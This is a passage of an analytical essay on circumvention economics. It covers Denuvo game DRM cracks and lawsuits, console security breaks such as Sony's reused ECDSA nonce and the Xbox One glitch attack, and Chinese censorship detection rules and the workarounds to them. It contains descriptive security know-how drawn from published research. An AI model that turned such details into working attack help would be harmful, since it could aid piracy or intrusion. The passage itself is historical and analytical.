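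For people who did not want to take that risk, an anonymous cracker called voices38 kept removing Denuvo from games one at a time. This slower method was also getting faster. Outlook Respawn called a full crack within weeks of a game's launch unheard of, which was true of the preceding few years, but it had happened in 2017. In early September 2026, after a 21-day pause, voices38 released five cracks at once. Sobiraj (2026), in *Voices38 brachte fünf Denuvo-Cracks auf einen Streich*, took this as a sign that the cracker's tools had become highly effective. If so, each separate crack was taking less work at the same time as the shared bypass was making many of them unnecessary.

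### Denuvo's technical response

At the end of March 2026, Irdeto said it was preparing updated protection for the affected games. It promised that the update would not slow games down and that Denuvo would not move below the operating system, where the bypass runs. These promises protect paying customers, but they also limit what Denuvo can do. Denuvo runs as an ordinary program, and a hypervisor can control much of the information an ordinary program receives. Kirigiri, who releases bypasses, has argued that Denuvo will therefore never be able to detect them properly.

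"Never" is probably too strong, because intercepting a program's operations can leave traces, such as small delays, that Denuvo could look for. The bypass makers could then try to hide the traces, which would start another cycle of repair and attack. But one repair might protect many new games at once.

It is uncertain whether the promised update has closed the shared bypass, or how long a typical new release goes uncracked at the end of 2026. The clearest evidence of release-day failures comes from the spring. Separate cracks have continued, with Voices38 releasing one in October for *Atomfall*, a game from March 2025, and one in November for *Phantom Blade Zero*, a 2026 game. On Volckmann's estimates, the *Atomfall* crack would have cost the game's publisher very little. The *Phantom Blade Zero* crack could have cost more, depending on how soon after release it came.

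### The lawsuit against voices38

On 14 September 2026 Denuvo sued the game cracker voices38 in a federal court in California over cracks for 26 games. Denuvo doesn't own the copyright in any of them, so it sued under a part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that forbids bypassing digital locks on copyrighted works and lets anyone harmed by a bypass sue. In *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM*, Van der Sar found no earlier case of Denuvo suing a cracker in a US court.

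The list included recent games such as *Resident Evil Requiem* and *007 First Light*, but 18 of the 26 had come out in 2023 or earlier. Cracks for those older games probably cost their publishers little. Denuvo had a stronger reason to act than any one publisher, because each crack makes Denuvo's product look less reliable to future customers.

Denuvo sued the game cracker voices38 without knowing who they were. In October the court allowed it to demand account details from three companies that voices38 appeared to have used. Van der Sar describes the results in *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto*. Discord had no email address, phone number or IP address for the account. Reddit raised eleven objections and handed over nothing. Valve, which runs Steam, provided records for seven accounts, but these had seven different email addresses, various billing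 names, and payment and login data from several countries. In late November Denuvo asked the court for another 90 days and said it was looking into cryptocurrency payments and a private file-sharing site.

In response to news of the lawsuit, Voices38 wrote on Reddit, "All is fine. Everything will continue as normal," which has been accurate so far.

DenuvOwO, by contrast, disbanded within two weeks, even though the lawsuit did not name it. The group had released bypasses for more than 60 games. TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026) reported that a member had cited legal action as a concern. Parreno (2026), in *Denuvo Files Subpoena To Identify Hacker 'voices38' on Discord and Steam*, concluded that the lawsuit was already discouraging other hackers. That is a fair reading of DenuvOwO's decision, but one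 group's exit is weak evidence about other hackers.

The lawsuit may have removed the attackers who were easiest to replace. MKDev had published its documentation, and *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an* (Sobiraj, 2026) cites a forum user who suspected that every DenuvOwO release included the bypass's source code. Another group could then continue the work without much difficulty. A second group, RUNE, had also learned to defeat Denuvo by this time. Cracking each game separately depends far more on rare individual skill. If Denuvo had identified and stopped one of the two people cracking its games between 2020 and 2025, the number of new cracks might have fallen sharply.

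An earlier case shows both the power and the limits of legal pressure. In 2018 Bulgarian police raided Voksi, a well-known cracker, after a complaint from Denuvo. Voksi stopped, but other groups defeated Denuvo's new protection the following year.

Denuvo could benefit from the current case even if it never learns the cracker's name. Van der Sar says a default judgment, which a court can issue when a defendant does not appear, would make it easier to get accounts and download links removed. Those removals would make cracks harder to find but no harder to produce. The US games industry has also asked the government to put voices38 on its list of "notorious markets" for piracy, but Van der Sar notes in *Game Industry Asks U.S. to Flag Denuvo Cracker 'voices38'* that earlier listings of FitGirl had not guaranteed success.

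### Does a shared method change the economics?

Volckmann's data end in 2022, when each game still needed its own crack. A game with Denuvo then had a good chance of going uncracked for its first twelve weeks. If a shared bypass works on every game on release day, and everyone who would use a crack is equally willing to use the bypass, every $50 million game loses about $10 million even with Denuvo.

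The second condition is doubtful because of the risk to users. Suppose only a quarter of those people accept the bypass, and the rest wait for an ordinary crack that arrives at week six. The bypass then costs the publisher a quarter of 20%, or 5% of revenue. The later crack adds three quarters of 5%, or 3.75%, for a total loss of 8.75%, about $4.4 million. Denuvo still saves the publisher $5.6 million compared with an ordinary crack on release day. The saving could be larger if the people most willing to endanger their computers are also the least likely to have bought the game. It would shrink if the bypass became safer and easier to use, as it did during its first few months.

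The shared method therefore damages Denuvo's business in proportion to how many people will use it. It also makes each repair more important. When each game needed separate work, time was the main limit on crackers, and Denuvo could rely on being too tedious to defeat very often. With a shared method, one update may determine whether dozens of games stay protected.

This history gives mixed support to the claim that circumvention gets easier over time. Denuvo made cracking slower and rarer for much of a decade. Then a new approach made most of that difficulty irrelevant by attacking the layer beneath the game. PC owners decide what runs at that layer, whereas console makers design both the hardware and the operating system, so they can try to keep attackers out of it.

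## Game consoles from the first Xbox to the Xbox One

Console makers often sell the machine at or below cost and earn the money back from games. If someone buys a subsidised console and pirates the games, the maker loses money. To prevent this, makers try to build consoles that run only approved software. Their control over the hardware, operating system and online service helps, but the attacker owns the console and can take it apart at home, over many years if necessary.

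### How a console decides what to run

A modern console starts by running its boot ROM, a small piece of code built into the chip at the factory. Not even the maker can change it afterwards. Engineers call it the root of trust because every later check depends on it.

The boot ROM loads the next program from storage and checks its digital signature. The maker creates signatures with a private key, and each console holds a matching public key that can check signatures but not create them. If someone has altered the program, the signature no longer matches and the console stops. Otherwise, the program runs and checks the next one in the same way, and so on up to the game.

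A valid signature shows only that the maker approved a program, and approved programs have bugs. Prado's *Breaking the console* describes how hackers got into the Wii through a *Zelda* game that mishandled a saved file in which the hero's horse had a very long name. Many consoles therefore run games under a hypervisor, which limits what a hijacked game can reach. Encrypted memory protects against owners who connect equipment to the circuit board to read or change data as it travels between chips.

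The maker can repair most of this software with an update. Some updates permanently burn out tiny fuses in the chip, which stops owners from going back to the vulnerable version. Owners have a reason to update because the maker's online servers can refuse consoles with old or modified software. In November 2009, Microsoft banned a reported 600,000 to one million modified Xbox 360s from its online service, which then had about 20 million members. That suggests roughly 3–5% of online players had a modified console, excluding pirates who stayed offline.

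### From launch to piracy

In the table below, a break is the first public defeat of one of the console's main protections. Practical piracy begins when ordinary owners can buy or download a way to play copied games made for that console. Firmware is the console's built-in system software.

| Console | Launch | First break | First practical piracy | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
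| Xbox | Nov 2001 | Early 2002: secret boot code recovered | Mid-2002, with an added chip | Fully broken |
| Xbox 360 | Nov 2005 | Mar 2006: disc drive altered | May 2006 | Fully broken, now by software alone |
| Wii | Nov 2006 | Early 2007: disc check defeated | Early 2007, with an added chip | Fully broken |
| PlayStation 3 | Nov 2006 | Jan 2010: hypervisor defeated | Aug 2010, with a USB device | Widely broken |
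| PlayStation 4 | Nov 2013 | Late 2015: system software defeated | Early 2018, on old firmware | Many firmware versions broken; no widely documented break of the boot ROM |
| Xbox One | Nov 2013 | 2024: partial; Mar 2026: full | None known | 2013 model fully broken; later models only partly |
| Switch | Mar 2017 | Dec 2017: system software defeated | Jun 2018 | Early units permanently open; later ones need an added chip |
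| PlayStation 5 | Nov 2020 | Late 2021: demonstrated; Oct 2022: released | 2023, on old firmware | Rapid cycle of breaks and repairs |
| Xbox Series X and S | Nov 2020 | 2024: partial | None known | No full break known |
| Switch 2 | Jun 2025 | Jun 2025: limited; Oct 2026: jailbreak | None known for Switch 2 games | Jailbreak repaired in Nov 2026 |

Pirates were using the Xbox, Xbox 360 and Wii within a year of launch. The PlayStation 3 went 45 months without piracy, the PlayStation 4 about 50 and the Switch 15, while the Xbox One has gone more than twelve years. If consoles had become steadily easier to break, as the cost claim implies, these periods should have become shorter. The first pirates on the PlayStation 4 and 5 also needed old firmware, so owners who had installed every update could not pirate games at that stage.

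### Three failures of design

Sony signed PlayStation 3 software with a standard method called ECDSA, which needs a new secret number for every signature. Sony used the same number each time. The research group fail0verflow revealed the mistake in December 2010, and anyone with two signatures could then work out Sony's private key. In simplified form, a signature *s* is:

*s* = (*z* + *r* × *d*) ÷ *k*

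Here *z* is a number calculated from the program, *d* is the private key, *k* is the number that should change each time, and *r* is a public number that depends on *k*. The real calculation uses remainders after division by a very large prime, but ordinary arithmetic shows the problem.

Suppose *d* is 7, *k* is 5 and *r* is 3. A program with *z* = 4 gets the signature (4 + 21) ÷ 5 = 5, and one with *z* = 14 gets (14 + 21) ÷ 5 = 7. The attacker knows everything except *d* and *k*. Subtracting the first signature from the second removes the private key *d* and leaves 7 − 5 = (14 − 4) ÷ *k*, so *k* is 5. The first signature is then 5 = (4 + 3*d*) ÷ 5, so *d* is 7. If Sony had changed *k* each time, the attacker would have had two equations with three unknowns.

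The hacker George Hotz published the key, which let people sign programs as if they were Sony. According to Prado, Sony could not easily revoke the key because the console's most basic checks depended on it. The mathematics of ECDSA was sound, but Sony's signatures had exposed the key.

Nintendo's Switch had a flaw in its boot ROM. A recovery mode accepted more data over USB than it had room for, and an attacker could use the excess to take control of the console before it checked any signatures. After researchers disclosed the flaw in April 2018, Nintendo could fix it only by changing the chip in new consoles, so millions of existing ones remained vulnerable. fail0verflow's *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit* notes that several people had found the bug independently, so keeping it secret would not have helped for long. The group had hesitated to publish for fear of helping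 pirates, but thought that makers of piracy chips might publish first.

The Xbox 360 was vulnerable because it relied on parts outside its main processor. On the first Xbox, the secret boot code travelled unencrypted between two chips, and the researcher Andrew Huang read it with custom equipment. Microsoft responded by putting the Xbox 360's security system inside the processor, as Copetti explains in a history of the console. But the disc drive was still a separate device with its own software, and hackers changed that software so that the drive reported copied discs as originals. The console's signature checks could not catch this, because an exact copy of an approved game has a valid signature.

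In 2011 hackers found that they could run unapproved programs on the Xbox 360 by causing a glitch, a brief electrical disturbance that makes a chip skip or garble an instruction. A well-timed pulse made the console accept a program that should have failed its check. The equipment was cheap and no software update could fix the problem, so Microsoft had to change the hardware.

The Xbox 360 has since become even easier to break. icode4.coffee's *Hacking the Xbox 360 Hypervisor Part 2* describes an attack that needs no soldering and starts from a bug in a skateboarding game's saved files. The researcher developed it on an already modified console, which let them watch the hypervisor while testing. *How the Peer Pressure softmod broke the Xbox 360 after 20 years* (Rob, 2026) reports that another software-only attack made the modification permanent in October 2026. The cost claim fits a single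 ageing machine much better than successive generations, because each break gives researchers better tools while the hardware stays the same.

### What Microsoft built for the Xbox One

Microsoft designed the Xbox One assuming that its owner was the attacker. Tony Chen, an engineer who worked on its security, explained the design publicly in 2019. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), an account of one of Chen's talks, says that Microsoft trusted only the main processor chip, whose smallest features measured 28 nanometres, making it too expensive to be worth altering. The designers assumed that an owner could tamper with everything else, including the memory, the drives and every connection on the circuit board. An exported AI chip that is supposed to report its own location poses a similar problem, because the buyer controls everything around it.

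Microsoft did not try to stop someone with a semiconductor maker's laboratory. Its target was that hacking a console should cost more than ten games, or about $600. Below that price, an owner who planned to pirate ten games would save money. What matters to such an owner is the cost per console:

cost per console = (cost of the research ÷ number of consoles hacked) + parts and labour for each console

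If the research costs $5 million, it adds $50 per console when spread over 100,000 consoles and $5 when spread over a million. Even very difficult research therefore cannot keep the price above $600 if the result is easy to repeat. The price stays that high only if the parts and labour are expensive too, and on earlier consoles the added chip typically cost about $50.

The Xbox One has a separate security processor inside the main chip, which checks each stage of the startup. Each stage receives only the keys it needs, which later stages can't use. The chip decrypts a game internally and encrypts it again with a different key before putting it in memory, so someone who taps the memory sees only encrypted data. The operating system's files are read-only, and restarting the console returns it to a state Microsoft has approved.

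Microsoft also planned for some of these defences to fail, and only the boot ROM had to stay secure without repairs. The talk summary in Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026) describes every layer above the boot ROM as disposable, because an attacker who broke one version did not get the keys to future updates and games.

### Was the PlayStation 4 also unbroken in 2019?

The abstract of Chen's *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (2019) says that the Xbox One and the PlayStation 4 had lasted almost six years without hackers cracking them for piracy or cheating. This was wrong about the PlayStation 4, because hackers had demonstrated control of its system software by the end of 2015. In December 2017 a developer called SpecterDev released an exploit for firmware 4.05, and within weeks people were using it to play copied games. A public exploit for firmware 5.05 followed in May 2018.

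Chen's statement would have been defensible if limited to up-to-date consoles. By late 2019 the PlayStation 4 was on firmware 7, which had no public jailbreak, and the known attacks had exploited software flaws that Sony could fix. But people had been pirating PlayStation 4 games for nearly two years. The PlayStation 4 and Xbox One went on sale in the same month with custom AMD chips, so the difference between them is some evidence that the Xbox One was unusually hard to break or unusually unattractive to attackers.

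### The break in March 2026

Markus Gaasedelen presented the first full break of the Xbox One at the RE//verse security conference in March 2026. The console's boot ROM contained only about 19 kilobytes of code. According to a summary of the talk in crtasm's Hacker News thread *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'*, researchers had already recovered this code by examining the chip under an electron microscope but had found no bugs in it. Gaasedelen therefore attacked the chip's power supply, as hackers had done with other consoles.

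Microsoft had expected this. The boot ROM pauses for random lengths of time, which makes it hard to disturb a particular instruction, and the chip does not provide the usual diagnostic signals. Gaasedelen had to develop new tools to learn what the chip was doing, according to a passage Schneier (2026) quotes in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*.

The attack, called Bliss, needs two glitches to work during the same startup. One stops the chip from switching on its memory protection, and the other takes control while the boot ROM is copying the next program. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* puts each glitch's chance of success at about 1%, so both work in about one of every 10,000 attempts. If an attempt took one second, the average wait would be nearly three hours. Finding settings that worked this often took millions of trials.

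When both glitches succeed, the attacker controls the console completely and can decrypt its games and firmware. Microsoft cannot repair the flaw with an update. However, Pure Xbox reports that the attack works only on the 2013 model, not the later Xbox One S or Xbox One X. It also requires several hardware changes. Someone could build a chip that repeats the attack automatically, but each owner would need to install it. Microsoft could also still use its servers to identify 2013 consoles and treat them as suspect.

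Gaasedelen's presentation came about twelve years and four months after the console's launch. Microsoft had replaced the 2013 model in 2016 and ended production of all Xbox One versions in 2020. The existence claim was true of the 2013 console, but the timing claim was not, because nearly all the sales the safeguard was meant to protect had already happened.

An exploit called Collateral Damage broke into part of the console's system in 2024, and other researchers used that access to extract decrypted games. Press descriptions of the console as unhackable until 2026 are therefore slightly exaggerated. However, one of the exploit's developers wrote on Hacker News that it was not a proper hack of the console, because it never reached the underlying operating system that controls the rest.

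### Did too few people try?

The blog post *The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Finally Got Hacked* argues that Microsoft's best defence was "making a console nobody cared enough to spend months on." Most of the games were also available on PC, where pirates could copy them more easily. People could also pay $19 for Microsoft's developer mode, which let them install home-made programs and emulators, which imitate older consoles, without breaking the console's security.

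The idea that lawful access reduces the number of attackers is much older than the Xbox One. XboxDevWiki's *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System* points out that the first Xbox used one system to block Linux, home-made software and copied games. This gave people with three different aims a reason to break the same system. Hobbyists who wanted Linux might have had no interest in piracy, but once they found a way in, pirates could use it too.

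The PlayStation 3 seems to support the argument. Sony let owners install Linux but dropped the feature from new models in September 2009. Hotz defeated the hypervisor in January 2010, Sony removed Linux from existing consoles in April, and piracy followed in August. In its December 2010 talk, fail0verflow said that the console had survived so long largely because skilled hobbyists had no need to attack it. But lawful access also gave attackers a starting point, since Hotz ran his attack from the Linux system that Sony had allowed.

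The dates make the explanation less convincing for the Xbox One. Developer mode arrived on ordinary consoles in 2016, the same year Microsoft began regularly releasing its own new games on Windows. Between 2013 and 2016, attackers had the usual reasons to break the console but did not succeed. Their failure is only modest evidence of good design, because nobody had made piracy practical on the PlayStation 4 by then either.

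Gaasedelen's work is better evidence because it shows how hard the boot ROM was to break for someone who did try. If more people had tried, they might have found the double glitch several years earlier, but they would still have faced code with no known bugs and an attack that usually failed, and each console would have needed new hardware. Lack of interest probably explains part of the twelve-year delay, but not why the attack was so hard to repeat.

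Microsoft may also have contributed to the low motivation to attack the console. A commenter in the same Hacker News discussion recalled a Microsoft developer describing developer mode as a deliberate way to divide hobbyists from pirates. If that is right, lawful access was one of the console's safeguards, and a cheap one compared with a custom security processor. This safeguard may weaken if the maker removes some of that access. The blog post suggests that restrictions on emulators gave people a new reason to attack the Xbox One, although by then few were still interested.

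Sony may have given hackers more reason to attack the PlayStation 5. *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles* (Barr, 2026) links a surge in hacking to Sony's announcement that it would stop making discs for new games by 2028. Microsoft had annoyed players less, because it gave them digital licences for games they owned on disc. Barr's explanation is plausible, but AI tools for finding flaws improved over the same period, so it is unclear how much of the surge came from the change in motive.

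### AI and the faster cycle of 2026

AI helped break the Switch 2's protections. Hackers had gained some control on launch day in June 2025, but the console's other protections confined them to a single program. On 22 October 2026, Sammy Hajhamid released a jailbreak made with the help of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It let owners run home-made software and modify games, but they had to redo it every time they switched the console off. Parreno (2026), in *Nintendo's Switch 2 Console Has Been Jailbroken In Record Time*, noted that the jailbreak could not run copied games.

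The jailbreak started from *SmileBASIC 4*, a programming tool that Nintendo sold in its online shop. Nintendo appears to have withdrawn the tool within a day. Doolan (2026), in *Switch 2 Supposedly Jailbroken Via Software-Only Exploit*, reports that firmware 23.5.0 then closed the hole on 10 November, 19 days after the release. Hackers can still take over certain games but can no longer use them to get into the rest of the system. Nintendo's terms also allow it to disable modified consoles, according to Notebookcheck's *Switch 2*.

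Sony has had more trouble. In late September 2026, a jailbreak called Relapse worked on every PlayStation 5 with firmware up to version 13.60, which was about two months old. TechSpot's *A new PS5 jailbreak works on almost every firmware version* (2026) said the jailbreak took less than a minute and could run a pirated copy of *Marvel's Wolverine*, which had gone on sale two weeks earlier. Relapse did not work on firmware 14.00, which Sony had already released, but most new consoles in shops still had an older version.

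By mid-October, Sony required firmware 14.10 for online access (Frank, 2026, *PS5-Jailbreak oder PSN?*), so owners had to choose between keeping the jailbreak and playing online. Days later, hackers broke the latest firmware, which was less than three weeks old. But they could not yet extract protected game files, which pirates need to copy new titles (Antipov, 2026, *PS5 снова взломали. Последняя прошивка продержалась меньше трёх недель*).

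On 3 December, VGC's *Sony updates PS5 firmware for the fourth time in six weeks* (2026) reported another fix. mobiFlip's *PlayStation 5 bekommt Update* (2026) credits AI with helping hackers find new flaws so quickly. Hawking (2026) was more cautious in October, in *The Jailbreak Floodgates Are Opening for Sony's Playstation*, suspecting AI but noting that only the hackers could confirm it. Hawking wrote that finding flaws used to take a few specialists months, and that Sony would struggle to respond if a jailbreak followed each update within hours.

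Sony still has a strong way to make people install its fixes. In November, according to GamesRadar+'s *Sony issues mandatory PS5 update to play GTA 6*, it required a firmware update to play *Grand Theft Auto VI*, one of the most eagerly awaited games in years. Owners who stayed on older firmware to keep a jailbreak could not play a legitimate copy at launch, and to play a pirated copy they would have to wait until someone extracted the game from a console with the newer firmware.

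## Internet censorship in China, Russia and Iran

A government that censors the internet keeps control of the network, unlike a console maker, whose hardware is in the attacker's hands once it is sold. Foreign traffic enters the country through companies that the state owns or licenses, so officials can change the filtering rules for everyone at once. The attackers are people who want to read a banned newspaper, message a relative abroad or watch Netflix, along with the volunteers and businesses that write tools for them. The attackers can also change their software within a day. Both sides can therefore repair what the other breaks, and in China they have been doing so for more than twenty years.

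### How a censor blocks traffic

Computers on the internet find each other by numerical IP addresses and exchange data in packets, each labelled with its destination. In address blocking, the oldest form of internet censorship, the censor lists the addresses of forbidden sites and network equipment discards any packet sent to them. Censors also give false answers when a computer looks up the address of a banned site by name.

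But a site can move to a new address, or share one with thousands of harmless sites. Censors therefore also use deep packet inspection, which examines the contents of packets as well as their labels. In 2006 Clayton, Murdoch and Watson studied how China's filtering system, the Great Firewall, cut off connections containing banned keywords. The firewall sent the computers forged messages to end the connection, and *Large-scale Spatiotemporal Characterization of Inconsistencies in the World's Largest Firewall* (2014) recounts that users could get through by ignoring them. Encryption now hides the text of most web pages, but an ordinary encrypted connection still usually begins with the website's name, which the censor can read.

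Censors use active probing to find servers that help people get around blocking. When equipment detects a suspicious connection, government computers contact the same server and pose as users. If the server responds as a circumvention tool would, the censor blocks its address. Batke and Edelson's *IV. Evading the Locknet* dates China's automated probing to 2011 at the latest. The probes come from a large and changing set of addresses, so a server's operator can't ignore them all without also turning away real users.

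### How people get through

Most circumvention tools use a proxy, a server abroad that fetches the banned page and passes it on. The censor's equipment detects only a connection to the proxy. A virtual private network (VPN) works similarly and encrypts the traffic between the user and the server. However, once the censor learns the proxy's address, it can block that address too.

Tor, a free, volunteer-run system, originally published the addresses of its servers, and in 2009 China's censors used the list to block them all. Tor responded with bridges, entry servers left off the public list. By 2016, according to Batke and Edelson, the censors were downloading the code of each new Tor release and blocking the addresses inside it before anyone in China could use them.

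Other tools disguise the traffic itself. Some make it resemble ordinary web browsing, which is hard to do convincingly because small differences from a real browser can expose it. Others encrypt every byte so that the traffic has no recognisable features.

Developers can also route traffic through a service that the censor is reluctant to block. In a technique called domain fronting, an app such as Signal addressed its traffic to a big cloud company and put the real destination inside the encryption. The cloud company's servers then forwarded it. To stop this, a censor had to block a company that thousands of businesses depended on. Domain fronting worked for several years, until Google and Amazon changed their systems in 2018 to disallow it. Some observers attribute the change to pressure from Russia. The censors had found no technical solution, but the method depended on companies that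 had little reason to keep taking the risk of being blocked.

### Collateral damage

Collateral damage, the harm a censor does to traffic it doesn't want to block, is the main limit on how strict a censor can be, much as false positives limit how strict an AI company can make its classifiers. Some of this damage occurs outside the censor's country. For example, China's false answers to address lookups have disrupted communication between people in other countries.

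Russia's attempt to block the messaging app Telegram in April 2018 caused collateral damage. Telegram kept moving between IP addresses that belonged to Amazon and Google, so the regulator, Roskomnadzor, blocked millions of them. Shops, games and other services stopped working for many Russians, while Telegram mostly stayed available. Russia formally lifted the ban two years later.

China limits the damage from circumvention by allowing some of it. Businesses can reach foreign services through state-approved VPNs, which the authorities can monitor. Like Microsoft's developer mode on the Xbox One, this leaves fewer people with a reason to help others get around the censorship.

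### China's block on fully encrypted traffic

On 6 November 2021, two days before a major Communist Party meeting, people in China reported that their Shadowsocks servers had stopped working. Shadowsocks is a popular proxy tool that encrypts every byte. Its designers had hoped that censors could not write a rule to catch traffic with no recognisable features. Wu, Sippe and colleagues worked out what had changed by sending test packets from rented computers in China to servers in the United States and recording which ones triggered a block. They published their findings in *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic* at the 2023 USENIX Security conference.

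They found that the firewall made no attempt to recognise Shadowsocks. It exempted traffic that looked ordinary and blocked whatever was left. It examined only the first packet of data from the user's computer, and let the connection continue if the packet met any of these conditions:

- It had an average of at most 3.4 ones, or at least 4.6, in each eight-bit byte.
- Its first six bytes were printable characters, such as letters and digits.
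- More than half of its bytes were printable.
- It contained more than 20 printable bytes in a row.
- Its opening bytes matched one of the two standard web protocols, HTTP and TLS.

Encrypted data looks random, so about half its bits are ones, or four per byte. A random 100-byte packet therefore has about 400 ones. To escape under the first condition, it would need 340 or fewer, or 460 or more, which happens by chance about once in 40,000 packets. Ordinary traffic usually contains readable text or long runs of zeros, so it passes easily.

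To estimate how much innocent traffic these rules would block, Wu and colleagues applied them to 1.7 billion connections at the University of Colorado Boulder without blocking any. The rules matched about 0.6%, but circumvention traffic is also rare. If one connection in a thousand went to a proxy, the rules would catch 1,000 proxy connections and about 6,000 innocent ones in every million, so six of every seven blocks would be mistakes.

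China avoided most of this damage by applying the rules to only some foreign addresses. In a scan of 5.5 million addresses outside China, 98% were unaffected. The rest belonged mainly to data centres that rent servers cheaply to anyone, where people often set up proxies. If one connection in 20 to those data centres went to a proxy, only about one block in ten would be a mistake.

Even there, the firewall blocked only about 26% of the connections that matched its detection rules, apparently at random. A proxy user who opens ten connections still has a 95% chance of triggering at least one block, and each block cuts off that server for up to three minutes. A program that isn't being used for circumvention and connects only once will probably get through.

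On 13 January 2022, the researchers gave tool developers a workaround that made the start of a connection match one of the exemptions. Three developers had added it by the next day. The paper calls it a stopgap that China could block fairly easily, but it still worked in February 2023. The table shows the longer contest over this type of tool.

| Date | Move |
|---|---|
| May 2019 | China flags suspicious first packets, then probes the servers |
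| September 2020 | Redesigned tools resist the probes and work again |
| November 2021 | China blocks in real time, without waiting for a probe |
| January 2022 | Tools adopt the workaround |
| October 2022 | China starts blocking proxies that use TLS, the standard web encryption |
| March 2023 | China stops the real-time blocking introduced in November 2021 |

The last two dates come from Wu's slides for a later talk on the same research. The slides also list political anniversaries and party meetings alongside the firewall's changes, and several of these events fell within days of a change. China may have dropped the rules because the workaround had made them useless, or because they had served their purpose during a sensitive period. Either way, the rules worked for about ten weeks against the tools that updated first, and for longer against those that were slow to update.

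The Great Firewall is no longer the only internet filter in China. *A Wall Behind A Wall* (2025) found that Henan province had built its own, which sometimes blocked ten times as many websites as the national system but was cruder and easier to get past.

### What the Geedge leak revealed

Until recently, almost everything outsiders knew about the firewall came from tests like these. On 11 September 2025, more than 500 gigabytes of source code, work logs and internal messages leaked from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells censorship equipment, and a state research laboratory that works with it. Wu reports in *Geedge & MESA Leak* that Geedge serves provincial governments, including those of Xinjiang, Jiangsu and Fujian, and also sells to foreign governments.

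The leak suggests that outside tests miss most of what censors block. *Geedge Cases* (Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues, 2026) extracted 6.9 million website names from the files and tested them from five locations. Of the blocked names it found, 93.7% (nearly 299,000) were missing from the two lists researchers normally use.

The files also show that defenders can reuse their work across countries, an advantage usually associated with attackers. Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* describes Geedge's product as a ready-made system for governments that could not easily build their own. According to a research index from Lantern, which makes a circumvention tool, Geedge passes methods it develops for one client to the others. For example, the company developed a way of blocking Psiphon, another such tool, for Myanmar and then tested it for Ethiopia.

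Circumvention methods also spread between countries. The workaround that Wu and colleagues designed for China helped in Iran, where one provider said its service went from completely blocked to 850,000 daily users after adopting a version of it.

### The students who ignored a free bypass

The economists Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, studied whether people would bother to get past censorship if they could. In late 2015, they recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two Beijing universities without mentioning censorship. They set aside the 331 who already used circumvention tools and randomly divided the other 1,476 into groups.

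About two thirds of the students received a free 18-month subscription to one of the best circumvention tools available in China, which normally cost $25 a month and took less than a minute to set up. About two thirds of this group were also encouraged for four months to read foreign news, first through newsletters about blocked websites and then through four quizzes, each with a $2.50 reward. The quiz answers were on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. Some students without the tool got the same newsletters and quizzes, so that the researchers could separate the effect of encouragement from that of access.

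Of the students who received only free access to the circumvention tool, 55% activated it. When students were offered a free subscription to Youku, a Chinese video service, 86% activated it within a week, so the invitation itself does not explain the lower uptake. More than a quarter of those who activated the circumvention tool hardly used it later, and fewer than 5% of the active users regularly visited foreign news sites. Of every 1,000 students given this free, fast tool, about 400 kept using it and at most 20 regularly read blocked foreign news.

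Encouragement raised activation by 14 percentage points, and while the quizzes were running, students who had activated the tool read the *New York Times* for an average of 5.6 minutes a week. The newsletters alone had achieved almost nothing. Many students kept reading after the payments stopped, and about 23% paid to renew their access when the free subscription ended. Stanford SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?* reports that, among other effects, these students were 42.4% more likely to know about protests in Hong Kong and were more pessimistic about China's economy.

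Chen and Yang concluded that the students had underestimated how valuable uncensored news would be to them. Fear seems a weaker explanation, since a few dollars were enough to overcome it. Most students also used the tool to visit pornographic sites, even though they knew it logged their browsing. But that is poor evidence about whether they feared political consequences, and such fear may have kept some students from reading foreign news.

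The 55% excludes students who already had a circumvention tool, who made up 22% of participants at the more prestigious university and 3.4% at the other. Most of the students with the strongest demand were in that group, so the figure describes people who had not cared enough to look for a way around the censorship. Even so, the result is a serious problem for the reach claim, because most people who receive a free, fast and easy bypass may still never use it for what the censor fears.

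Knowledge did not spread far either. When a student read foreign news and knew about a censored event, their roommate was only 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. News spreads only if each person who hears it is interested enough to pass it on, whereas a pirated film is as good as the original for everyone who downloads it.

### Why a leaky firewall can still work

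In *Censored*, the political scientist Margaret Roberts argues that China's government benefits from a firewall that people can get past. Censorship works like a tax. It makes some information slightly slower, more expensive or less convenient to reach, and most people read something else instead.

Roberts distinguishes this friction from flooding, in which the government publishes large amounts of distracting material, and from fear of punishment. Friction and flooding have an advantage over open threats because they redirect people without making the censorship obvious, as Roberts explained to Farrell in *China is weaponizing online distraction*. A page that loads slowly, for example, might just have a bad connection. New Books Network's *Margaret E. Roberts, "Censored"* adds that journalists and activists, who will put up with the inconvenience, may face punishment instead. The public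 and its most politically active members then have different information, which makes it harder for them to act together.

Domestic alternatives make friction much more effective, because people who never come across a blocked page have no reason to look for a VPN. One circumvention user told researchers that they had set up a family chat on Signal, but their parents saw no reason to leave WeChat, where everyone else was.

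This strategy fails when the censor suddenly takes away something people already use, which Margaret Roberts calls the Achilles heel of friction. When China blocked Instagram in September 2014, many users got a VPN to keep looking at photographs. Stanford APARC's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts* reports that they then moved on to banned political material.

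Roberts's argument fits a defender who is trying to influence a large population. If 95% of people never try to get past the firewall, the government has achieved most of its aim. The argument is much less reassuring for a defender who fears what a single determined person might do, because that person is the most willing to spend the time and effort needed to get around the controls.

### How many people get past China's firewall

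Estimates of how many people in China use circumvention tools vary by a factor of ten.

| Period | Estimate | Who cites it |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | About 3% of internet users regularly bought tools | Chen and Yang |
| 2012 | 1–8% | Chen and Yang |
| 2015 | About 5% of urban residents | Chen and Yang |
| 2015 and 2018 | About 30% of internet users | Batke and Edelson |
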